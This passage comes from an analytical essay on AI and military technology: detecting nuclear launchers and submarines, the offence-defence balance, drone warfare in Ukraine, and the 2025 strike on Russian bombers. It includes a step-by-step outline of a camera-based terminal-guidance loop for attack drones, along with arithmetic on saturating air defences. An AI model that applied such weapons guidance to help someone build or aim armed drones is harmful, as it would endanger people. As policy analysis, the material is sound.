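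How much risk an attacker would accept is a matter of judgement. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small probability of retaliation is enough. On this view, an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying the whole arsenal would still be deterred by the 10% chance of losing cities.

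### Finding launchers on land

Researchers had argued for years about whether an attacker could track mobile missiles before Lieber and Press published *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argued that the United States could now attempt the same task with better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could pass the results to commanders much faster. They supported their argument with geospatial analysis and unclassified models, but conceded that finding mobile forces remained a major challenge. They concluded that states could no longer take concealment for granted, which is a weaker claim than that a disarming strike would work. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, also described a growing ability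 to attack mobile nuclear forces.

Cameras alone cannot cover the hiding areas. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that because of darkness and cloud, satellites can photograph land only about 30% of the time. They checked the 2021 weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four would have been visible at once for only 0.7% of the year.

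Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they can produce sharp images only of a small area, and their images of a large area are coarse. They can also detect moving vehicles by the change in frequency that motion causes in the radar echo, but a launcher can escape this by parking. In 2007 the U.S. Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build. According to Fetter and Sankaran, it could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20–40% of the time. Raising this to 75% would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra one would have cost about $1 billion.

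In the doctoral thesis *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald (2021) simulated satellite constellations and the attacks they would support on a large and a smaller nuclear power. Tracking launchers took at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. Many countermeasures were cheap or already available, so MacDonald thought such systems were unlikely to meaningfully threaten mobile missiles.

Cost is a weaker objection now than those figures suggest. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5–10 million each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that such a satellite can survey roughly a hundredth as much ground as a large satellite in the 2007 study. About 2,100 of them would therefore match the study's 21 large satellites, for $10–21 billion before launch costs. The comparison is rough, since a small antenna is worse at distinguishing a slow lorry from the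 ground around it. Still, Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. The countermeasures in MacDonald's thesis remain a problem for the attacker even if the satellites become cheap.

AI helps most with recognizing targets. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Military parades also provide pictures of launchers for training a detector. He thinks such software could reduce the areas an attacker has to search and bomb by orders of magnitude.

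A detector trained on pictures of launchers will not help if the launcher looks like something else. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union had a programme to put a nuclear missile in a vehicle that looked identical to a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran argue that even the sharpest satellite image could not have distinguished these vehicles from the hundreds of thousands of ordinary lorries on Soviet highways. The disguise turns existing traffic into decoys, giving the attacker more targets to check at no extra cost to the defender.

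Once the attacker has recognised a launcher, it has to know where the launcher will be when a weapon arrives. A launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres after a 30-minute missile flight. If one nuclear warhead disables any launcher within 3 kilometres, an attacker who cannot redirect the missile in flight needs at least 100 warheads to cover that area. If the missile arrives in ten minutes, the area is about 310 square kilometres and the attacker needs at least a dozen warheads. These numbers are lower if roads and hills limit where the launcher can go, or if the driver has stopped for the night.

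An attacker with many warheads can therefore make up for poor tracking. This may be why Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that the launchers of China's DF-31 missile were not guaranteed to survive, given the size of the American arsenal, even though Li doubted that a proposed American radar system could track them persistently.

Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind because Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison until they raise their alert level. The attacker would not need to track launchers in garrison, and the only weapons in unknown places would be a few submarines at sea. A state can reduce this danger by always keeping some launchers on the move, though this is expensive and wears out the launchers. More satellites would make it easier to see crews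 preparing to leave, which is one way better detection could create an incentive to strike first.

### Finding submarines by sound

Seawater blocks radio waves and most light, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. A passive sonar is an array of underwater microphones that picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It emits nothing, so it does not reveal the listener. One array gives the direction of a sound, and the listener can work out the distance by manoeuvring.

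Engineers calculate whether a sonar will detect a submarine in decibels, a scale on which each additional 10 means ten times the intensity:

signal above the noise = submarine's noise − loss on the way − background noise + gain from the array and its software

A sonar detects a submarine if the sound it receives from the submarine exceeds a threshold. Where sound spreads equally in all directions, it weakens by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If a listener can just detect a submarine 20 kilometres away, it has to come within 2 kilometres to detect a new design that is 20 decibels quieter, and the area it can watch at any moment falls by 99%. Real ranges also depend on temperature and depth, which bend the sound. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) models how warming affects detection ranges and finds that they are shrinking in most of the areas it covers.

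Lieber and Press point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. This shows that a whole fleet can be vulnerable without its owner noticing, but those submarines were much noisier than the American ones. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, observes that passive detection ranges now appear to be shrinking for all submarines, despite better sonar. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

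Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes almost no noise. However, the submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can get a useful echo, and can leave.

An open-ocean search must also cover a very large area, since American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres. Suppose the area is 30 million square kilometres, and each searching vessel travels at 20 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres, a generous range given the collision. One vessel would need 75,000 hours, or more than eight years, to cover the area once. A hundred vessels, twice the number of attack submarines in the American navy in 2022, would need a month.

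During that month, the target can move into water that the vessels have already searched. If the target and the vessels move at random, the chance that they have found it after a time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the time needed to cover the area once. The chance is 63% after one month and 95% after three. To destroy several submarines at once, the attacker would have to follow the first ones it found for months while still looking for the last. Nearly all the vessels that found a submarine would have to stop searching to follow it.

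Software has to decide whether each faint sound is a submarine. According to Stefanick, a large search involves thousands or millions of these decisions an hour, so even a tiny false-alarm rate would keep crews busy checking whales and fishing boats. Machine learning can help by picking out steady tones, such as those of a pump or a propeller shaft, from the noise. If it added 3 decibels of gain, the detection range would increase by about 41% and the area within range would double, but a submarine that was 3 decibels quieter would cancel the gain.

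### The "transparent oceans" debate

Some analysts have recently argued that new sensors, underwater drones and AI could together make the oceans transparent. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez 2026, *International Security*) examines the technologies that feature most in this debate. A talk on the same research, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, describes the method. For each technology, Sanchez asked what currently limits detection, whether the new device addresses that limit, and roughly how much it could improve detection. Such order-of-magnitude estimates can rule out a sensor that is a thousand times too weak, but they are little help in judging one that is only half as good as it needs to be.

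Sanchez found that only one application, using AI to process passive sonar signals, could improve detection, and judged its gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the present limits. Satellites and lasers would need technical advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future.

A quantum magnetometer may measure a submarine's distortion of the Earth's magnetic field very precisely, but the distortion is small and, as Stefanick notes, detectable only nearby. In *China's Undersea Strategy*, testimony to a commission of the U.S. Congress, Horowitz (2026) mentions a quantum sensor that Chinese researchers have tested on a drone, and says that tracking submarines with such sensors would require a huge network. A fast, shallow submarine produces surface waves 10 to 20 centimetres high. Radar satellites might detect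 these waves, but only in their most detailed mode, so their operators would already have to know where to look. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable surface waves.

Sanchez relied on unclassified literature, so a secret breakthrough could prove the assessment wrong. According to the Belfer Center's summary of the article, the finding of no meaningful near-term threat also applies only to "currently survivable" fleets. Noisy submarines, or a fleet with only one vessel at sea, may not be survivable even today.

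Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to detect than American ones and have to pass close to American allies when they leave port. Both countries therefore keep them in protected seas near home, which naval officers call bastions, and guard them with aircraft, ships and attack submarines. Stefanick expects new sensors to help the guards more than the hunters, since a navy can more easily install and maintain equipment near its own coast than near an opponent's. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

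Horowitz describes China's "Transparent Ocean" programme as a planned network of seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, with AI to fuse the data in a layer called the "Deep Blue Brain". It is still in development, and he thinks the difficulty of communicating underwater makes an AI-enabled transparent ocean unlikely. But he considers the programme a clear threat over time to American superiority near China. The American attack submarines it might detect there are also the main danger to China's missile submarines. If the network worked, it could therefore strengthen China's second-strike capability while leaving American missile submarines in the open ocean largely unaffected.

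Underwater drones might avoid the search problem by following a submarine from its base. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* advises the U.S. military to assume that drones will eventually be able to track its missile submarines. It concedes that such drones still need better batteries, propulsion and sonar. Developers may well solve these problems, but a drone also has to report what it finds, either by coming up to use a radio or by making a sound that the submarine's protectors could hear too.

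### Whether the defender would adapt

Defenders can do a lot without advanced technology. Nikita Lalwani, in the interview with Winter-Levy, mentions decoy vehicles that look and behave like launchers, and nets over roads. In a war, a state could also attack surveillance satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. Winter-Levy adds that a navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, and that driving launchers faster enlarges the area an attacker has to hit. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly simple and cheap to counter radio interception by deploying hundreds of false transmitters for each real one.

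The defender can also keep its best tricks out of peacetime exercises, so the attacker's software would not have been trained or tested on them before the strike. A government planning a disarming strike gets no second attempt, whereas an army in Ukraine whose detector fails on a new kind of net can collect pictures of the net and retrain the detector the following week.

A defender can adapt, however, only if it knows that it has become vulnerable. Other states would easily notice thousands of new satellites, but Winter-Levy warns that they may not notice if AI gets more out of data the attacker already collects. Even a government that does know may take years to build tunnels or quieter submarines. For Winter-Levy and Lalwani, the critical question is therefore whether AI progresses faster than other states adapt. If it does, defenders could be vulnerable for a time before they respond.

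### Would a large lead in AI break deterrence?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani nevertheless expect deterrence to hold, mainly because no one can test a disarming strike against the real target. Even if software gave the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon, an American president would have to believe that the positions were correct despite all the countermeasures, and launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on that belief. A single missed submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. They think some of these obstacles would remain even if AI improved very suddenly, since armed forces would still have to test, plan and rehearse the attack without the opponent noticing.

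Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that cost has protected deterrence more than physics has, since an attacker's main obstacle is affording enough satellites, drones and precise missiles. By the mid-2030s, AI that does most of the engineering could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead could then build faster than its opponent could respond. In a longer essay, Pimpale estimates that this build-up would take two to five years once the lead was large enough. The attacker would also need missile defences to stop any weapons that survived the strike.

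Pimpale's figures only partly support the factor of ten. At two American launch companies, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending and administration for another 21–22%. If AI eliminated both, 31–51% of the cost would remain, so the companies' products would become two to three times cheaper. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components. That is possible, since much of the price of a satellite part covers design and testing, but Pimpale gives only one example, an instrument that measures a satellite's orientation.

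For submarines, the argument relies on radar that detects wakes and on lasers that reach down to 200 metres. Sanchez and Pimpale disagree on this point. If Sanchez is right, making these satellites ten times cheaper gives the attacker more sensors that still cannot find a deep, slow submarine. The argument is stronger for launchers on land, because radar can detect a lorry and the number of satellites limits how often it can be observed. But cheaper satellites still do not help the attacker distinguish a launcher from an identical commercial vehicle.

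*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that expects AI progress to be extremely fast, takes a position between the two. Its author doubts that finding and destroying weapons would be enough to defeat deterrence, partly because decoys are cheap, but argues that nuclear weapons only protect a state for a time. The state eventually loses its ability to resist unless it can use that time to develop its own AI and protect its weapons. On this reasoning, the United States could probably not disarm China, which has its own AI industry. Russia would be in a worse position over the long term, and small nuclear powers would be in the worst.

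These writers disagree about what keeps missiles hidden and how quickly a threatened state could respond. If missiles stay hidden because the attacker's budget is limited, a large lead in AI could overcome that. If the necessary information never reaches a sensor, or if no leader could be certain enough to act on it, more research and cheaper production help much less. The evidence favours Winter-Levy and Lalwani on submarines, at least quiet ones in the open ocean. It is less clear for mobile launchers, whose safety depends on whether they are out of their garages and on countermeasures that nobody outside the armed forces can check.

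The size of the arsenal may matter more than any of this. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each launcher has a 90% chance of destroying all of them if there are ten, but a 37% chance if there are 100.

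## Attack against defence

Drones and the software that guides them have made many attacks and some defences cheaper. Whether this shifts the offence-defence balance towards the attacker depends partly on how one measures the balance.

### Cost, force and the advantage of striking first

The simplest measure compares what each side spends in a single exchange. Public estimates put a Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, at roughly $20,000 to $50,000. A missile for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million, so a defender who fires one at a Shahed spends at least 80 times as much as the attacker. The shot may still be worthwhile if the drone is heading for a power station, but no defender can afford thousands of such shots.

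Another measure is the force an attacker needs to win. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) cites a definition under which the balance is 3:1 if a state must invest $3 million to defeat a defence worth $1 million. Armies have a similar rule of thumb, that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point where it tries to break through, because advancing troops are more exposed than troops behind cover. An army can inflict greater financial losses than it suffers in most exchanges and still lack the force to advance.

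First-strike advantage is what a side gains by attacking before its opponent does. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat it separately from the other two. Aircraft parked in the open are easy to destroy in the first hour of a war and much harder to destroy once they have dispersed, so even a state with strong defences may have a good reason to strike first. Crisis stability depends more on that reason than on the cost of the average exchange.

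### How a drone continues without its radio link

Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul* retells a New York Times account of an attack near Borysivka, a Russian-occupied village in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. A surveillance drone had spotted a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses. A pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jamming stopped both attempts. Another pilot then flew a Bumblebee, a small drone from a company led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. He selected the target and pressed a button, and the software took over. He lost contact with the drone during the approach, but it kept correcting its course and hit the building. A second drone filmed the explosion, but the footage did not show whether anyone inside was hurt.

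Engineers call this terminal guidance, because the software steers only the last part of the flight, after a person has chosen the target. A simple version works as follows:

1. The pilot flies the drone by radio until the target appears on the screen, and marks it.
2. The software stores the patch of the picture inside the mark.
3. In the next frame, it searches near the old position for the patch that looks most similar.
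4. It measures how far this patch is from the centre of the picture. If the camera covers 60 degrees across 640 pixels and the target is 64 pixels to the right of the centre, the drone has to turn about 6 degrees to the right.
5. The flight controller makes the turn, and the software repeats the search on the next frame, many times a second, until impact.

Once the pilot has marked the target, this loop does not use the radio. That helps most at the end of the flight, because jammers often stand close to what they protect, and hills and trees block the signal of a low-flying drone. It does not help if the drone loses its link before the pilot has found a target. The software can also lose the target behind smoke, or drift onto the background when a vehicle turns and looks different. A neural network trained to recognize vehicles from all sides is less prone to these errors but needs a more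 powerful computer. The system that Scharre watched in 2024 used only pixels, and he described its developer as essentially a man in his garage, so other armies and armed groups could probably build one too.

Drone hit rates are uncertain. Vernon, in *Imagining the Drone Air Force*, a personal blog, gives 10–50% for small attack drones and notes that many targets need several hits. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Neither army has published a controlled comparison. Ukrainian soldiers recorded 200,000 drone hits in June 2026, but a hit rate can't be calculated without the number of launches, which is missing.

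If Bondar's estimate is roughly right, guidance is worth far more than it costs. Suppose an ordinary drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time, and guidance adds $200 and raises the hit rate to 75%. The cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to about $930, and a pilot needs an average of 1.3 flights per hit instead of 6.7. At these prices, the cost per hit would break even if guidance raised the hit rate to only 21%.

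According to the manufacturer, Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025. UNIAN's *Мы создали монстра* adds that pilots speak of thousands more since then. It also reports that software on some drones now performs other functions, including take-off, navigation to the target area and target recognition, and that pilots can use an application to hand drones to one another or line them up for successive attacks. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units were using an autonomous drone from a company called The Fourth Law by October 2026. The company's founder told NPR that far superior capabilities can make a side 10,000 times more effective, but gave no measurement to support this figure.

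### Drones that choose their own target

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit a wall at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation, in which Ukrainian officials and drone experts concluded that no pilot had steered it. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap winged model, flying in a group of about six. A person had programmed it to fly to that petrol station. The officials and experts believe it was then supposed to find something it had been trained to recognise, probably the propane tanks, and dive at it.

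The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group was transmitting. This makes radio control unlikely, but a drone that flies blindly to stored coordinates does not need an antenna either. Investigators found better evidence inside, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, so they could see pictures of the terrain for navigation, and they said the code showed which kinds of object the drone was meant to attack.

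The Times reporters photographed such computers in the wreckage of two other drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The account of the code also comes from one side in the war. In Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, Bondar calls the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI, and says this would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians.

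If the reconstruction is correct, the drone was an autonomous weapon in the sense defined earlier, though a narrow one. People chose the petrol station as the target and left the software to choose the spot, which the drone missed. In Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, the drone expert Vadym Kushnikov describes it as a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to pursue certain objects. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine's former defence minister has said that Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea. In most AI-guided attacks in this war, a person has still picked the target.

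### Lanchester's laws

Cheap drones raise an old question about whether it is better to have a few good weapons or many poor ones. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a way to calculate the answer during the First World War. Suppose 100 good drones meet 400 cheap ones, all can shoot repeatedly, and each good drone destroys opponents ten times as fast as a cheap one.

If every drone can aim at any opponent, each side's losses depend on how many opponents are still shooting:

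good drones lost per minute = *b* × number of cheap drones

cheap drones lost per minute = *a* × number of good drones

Here *a* is the rate at which one good drone destroys opponents, and *b* is the rate for one cheap drone. Combining the two equations shows that *a* × (good drones)² − *b* × (cheap drones)² stays constant during the fight. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. This is called the square law. The good force has a strength of 10 × 100² = 100,000 and the cheap force 1 × 400² = 160,000, so the cheap force wins. The difference of 60,000 remains when no good drones are left, so √60,000, or about 245, cheap drones survive.

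A larger force benefits twice from its numbers because it fires more shots and spreads the opponent's fire over more targets. The second benefit disappears if the drones meet in a series of one-to-one duels. Each good drone then destroys ten cheap ones on average before it is lost, so the good force loses 40 drones in destroying all 400 cheap ones and wins with 60 left. This is the linear law, under which a force's strength is the effectiveness of each drone multiplied by the number of drones, rather than by the square of that number.

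| | 100 good drones | 400 cheap drones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 10 × 100² = 100,000 | 1 × 400² = 160,000 | Cheap force wins with about 245 left |
| Linear law | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 1 × 400 = 400 | Good force wins with 60 left |

The square law fits open country or open sky, where everybody can see and reach everybody else. The linear law fits narrow approaches, where only a few can fight at a time. It also fits unaimed fire into an area where the opponent is hiding, because a larger hidden force gives each shell more to hit. Real battles often fit neither law well.

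Software may determine which law is closer to the truth. Cheap drones that share one picture of the fight and divide the targets among themselves can take advantage of their numbers. If jamming cuts their links, some will arrive alone and others will shoot at the same target, so they will lose much of that advantage. A force that relies on numbers therefore needs either links that resist jamming or drones that can coordinate without them.

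### RAND's calculation of quantity against quality

Quantity against quality is another of the four contests in the 2026 RAND study by Burdette and his colleagues. ScienceBlog describes their central example, in which 300 advanced autonomous fighters with a 9:1 advantage in lethality fight 950 cheaper drones. Under the square law, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. The two sides would be equal at 900 drones, because a 9:1 advantage in lethality offsets a 3:1 disadvantage in numbers.

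The ratio of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the propeller-driven American P-51. The researchers think this is probably about the largest advantage anyone can achieve against a capable opponent. They also estimate that a piloted Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58. If the 300 advanced fighters cost as much as J-20s, the 950 drones would cost about a third less overall. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more overall. The drones need no pilot training, ejection seats or life support, and an air force can store them for years, as it does missiles.

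The conclusion depends heavily on the square law. Under that law, for a given budget, the cheap force wins if its aircraft are more than three times cheaper, and here they are 4.7 times cheaper. Under the linear law they would have to be more than nine times cheaper, and the 300 fighters would beat the 950 drones with about 194 left. The calculation also puts all the aircraft in the same fight, but over the Pacific a cheap aircraft with a short range might not get there. The study's advice to look for ways to use mass is reasonable, but the example does not show that quantity beats quality in general.

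### Saturating a defence

Lanchester's laws do not suit an attack by one-way drones on a city, because each drone and each interceptor can destroy at most one target. The defender's main problem in such an attack is running out of interceptors. Suppose it has 200, each with an 80% chance of stopping a drone. If 100 drones arrive, the defender can fire two interceptors at each. Both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so on average four drones get through. If 200 arrive, the defender can fire only one interceptor at each, and on average 40 get through.

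| Incoming drones | Interceptors fired | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | two at each | 4 |
| 150 | two at 50 drones, one at 100 | 22 |
| 200 | one at each | 40 |
| 300 | one at 200 drones, none at 100 | 140 |

Doubling the attack from 100 to 200 drones makes it ten times as damaging, and beyond 200 every additional drone gets through. The attacker can also gain by concentrating its drones on one city. If the 200 interceptors have a short range and the defender spreads them evenly over ten cities, 100 drones sent to one of them face 20 interceptors. These stop 16 drones, and 84 get through.

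These figures again assume independent failures. If a drone is simply too fast for the interceptors, firing two at it helps very little.

### What AI adds to the defence

The defender's results with the same 200 interceptors depend heavily on how it assigns them. If each crew picks one of the 100 incoming drones at random, some drones get four interceptors and others get none, and about 20 drones get through instead of four. Software that tracks every drone and gives each crew a different target prevents this. Crews can also coordinate by radio, but this is difficult when there are dozens of them and they have only a few minutes.

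The defender can also do better by firing one interceptor at each drone, checking the result, and firing again only if it missed. Against 160 drones, it first uses 160 interceptors and misses 32 drones, then fires 32 more, 192 in total. About six drones get through, compared with about 26 if it has to fire all 200 interceptors at once. This works only if the defender detects the drones early enough to fire twice and can quickly tell which ones it missed.

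Recognising decoys also helps the defender. Suppose an attacker sends 100 armed drones and 100 decoys against a defender with 200 interceptors. If the defender can't tell armed drones from decoys and fires one interceptor at each, 20 armed drones get through. If software could identify every decoy correctly, the defender could fire two interceptors at each armed drone, and four would get through. But if the software mistakes an armed drone for a decoy, the defender won't fire at that drone.

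The defender has to track the drones before it can assign interceptors. Ukraine uses a network of thousands of microphones to listen for drones and combines the data with radar. Software can then estimate where a drone will be in several minutes and send the crew that can reach it.

Ukraine has also replaced some missiles with interceptor drones, which makers have sold for roughly $1,000 to $5,000 each. A pilot flies the interceptor towards the target, and on some models terminal guidance takes over for the last part of the chase. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and succeeds half the time, the defender spends an average of $6,000 for each drone destroyed. That is a good exchange against a Shahed and a very good one against a Lancet, a Russian front-line attack drone that costs up to $68,000 according to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026). Against a basic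 Molniya, which cost about $1,500 in May 2026, the defender spends four times as much as the attacker.

Faster automation in air defence also increases the danger to friendly aircraft, two of which American Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

### Interception rates over Ukraine

The Ukrainian armed forces publish detailed figures, which newspapers repeat. The table takes these figures from three UA.News reports. *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) covers October, *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* covers a week in November, and *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (2026) covers one night. Jet-powered Shaheds are faster than the original propeller-driven version.

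| Period in 2026 | Drones launched | Share stopped | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 6,473 | 75% | 66% | 89% |
| 22–28 November | over 1,900 | 83% | 77% | 91% |
| Night of 28–29 November | 140 | 72% | 59% (55 of 93) | 98% (46 of 47) |

The November figures include decoy drones and the October ones apparently do not, so the rise from 75% to 83% partly reflects a different count. The rise from 66% to 77% for jet-powered drones is a fairer comparison, but the rate varies a lot and was 59% on one night. That attack was still going on when the air force published its count. Ukraine's armed forces are also assessing their own performance. They did not claim to have stopped 39 of the drones on the 59% night, which is consistent with the strikes on 27 places.

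Speed explains much of the difference. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cross a defended belt 60 kilometres deep, and one flying at 400 takes nine. An interceptor drone with a top speed of 300 can catch the slower drone from behind, but it can reach the faster one only if it is already in front of it. Crews told the BBC that some Shaheds had become too fast for their interceptors, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). In the week of 22–28 November, jet-powered drones made up about 60% of the drones launched and more than three-quarters of those that got through.

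In UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026), the aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse estimates that Ukraine stops 95 to 99% of conventional drones, more than the armed forces report. He adds that Russia planned to produce at least 3,000 jet-powered drones a month by the end of the year, and that nobody knows whether it can. Yet Russia launched 1,126 jet-powered drones in one week, a rate of more than 4,000 a month, so either it has already passed the target or it is using up a stock.

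The drones used near the front are cheaper and more numerous. Libertad Digital reports that, by the Ukrainian General Staff's count, Russia launched 7,947 Lancets and Molniyas from 29 October to 4 November 2026, and Ukraine shot down 7,225, or 91%. Russia therefore launched about 11 drones for each one that Ukraine did not shoot down, and some of the remaining drones will have missed or crashed. At $1,500 each, 11 Molniyas cost $16,500, which is still cheap if the one that remains destroys a gun or an armoured vehicle. Eleven Lancets cost about $750,000 at the highest estimate, so the same interception rate can make Lancets a poor investment while Molniyas remain worthwhile.

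None of these figures shows how much AI contributed. The General Staff credits aircraft, missiles, jamming, mobile gun crews and drone units together, without saying how many drones each stopped.

### Whether more weapons favour attack or defence

If AI makes weapons cheaper, both sides will probably have more of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that when attacker and defender expand their forces together, the growth helps the attacker in a ground invasion at first and the defender later.

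In their model, a border has ten places where an attack might come. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it has to overcome, and at most 1,000 soldiers can usefully fight in one place. Each side has 1,000 soldiers. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it puts 100 in each place. The attacker sends all 1,000 to one place, loses 200 and gets 800 through.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders in each place | Places attacked | Attackers who break through |
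|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

With small forces, the attacker can concentrate where the defender is thin. With large forces, the defender has no thin places left, and the attacker loses its advantage because it cannot put more than 1,000 soldiers in any one place. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of cyberattacks. If a program has ten unknown flaws and each side finds two at random, the attacker will on average have 1.6 that the defender has missed. If each finds five, the average is 2.5, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. In the RAND study, Burdette and his colleagues also suggest that AI could help cyber defence by removing many flaws before anyone uses the software, though the AI systems themselves give attackers a new target.

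Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect this reversal in missile defence. If both sides in the saturation example expand tenfold, 1,000 missiles meet 2,000 interceptors and 40 get through instead of four. To stop them all, the defender would need something like a wall of interceptors, but so many would get in one another's way. The damage therefore keeps growing with the size of the attack.

For swarms of drones, they think a later gain for the defence is plausible but far from certain. Defending drones could hover around a target, coordinate closely and fight several attackers in turn, so enough of them might close every gap in the defence. Today's interceptors mostly can't do this, because they can fly only briefly and are destroyed when they hit their first target. Guns could also matter more than defending drones, which would make the model less relevant.

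Ukraine offers a rough and ambiguous test. Ukrainian forces destroyed 2,939 Shaheds in November 2025, according to UNN's *In November, air defense forces destroyed over 9.7 thousand enemy air targets* (2025), and 4,859 in October 2026. The attacks were evidently large, yet Ukraine was still stopping about nine in ten of the slower drones, so their numbers had not overwhelmed the defence. But Russia responded by building faster drones, and a model in which both sides only buy more of the same weapons cannot predict the effect of that change.

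### Easier attack and the risk of war

Many scholars believe that war is more likely when attackers have the advantage. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) argues that it is far more likely when conquest is easy. Drones have mainly made destruction easier, and in Ukraine they have made conquest harder because armies cannot gather the vehicles they need to advance far. By Van Evera's reasoning, this should make invasion less tempting if leaders recognise it beforehand.

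*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* disputes the idea that states are always worse off as attack becomes easier. In its model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence requires large armies and any war that breaks out is still large. If attack becomes easier still, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. These are average outcomes, so they offer little reassurance to a government that expects to lose the short war.

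### The strike on Russia's bombers

Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, with drones hidden in lorries, is difficult to reconcile with any simple view of the balance between attack and defence. The Ukrainian government said it had used 117 drones after more than 18 months of preparation, and claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. Even on the lower estimate, drones that probably cost a few thousand dollars each destroyed bombers that Russia no longer builds.

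People did most of the work in the operation, although press reports often described it as an example of AI in war. Ukrainian agents brought the drones into Russia, hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins on lorries, and had drivers take them close to the bases. People chose the targets and opened the roofs by remote control. President Zelenskyy said each drone had its own pilot, and the pilots reportedly received pictures and sent commands through Russian mobile networks.

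Software had a smaller role, keeping the drones stable despite the delay on the mobile network. Ukraine's security service also said that some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and that the warheads went off automatically at their targets. According to press reports, the service had trained its software on pictures of old Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum. The service has not said how many drones finished the attack this way, and no outsider has checked its account. Some of the hits may have depended on AI, but most of the operation would have been possible without it.

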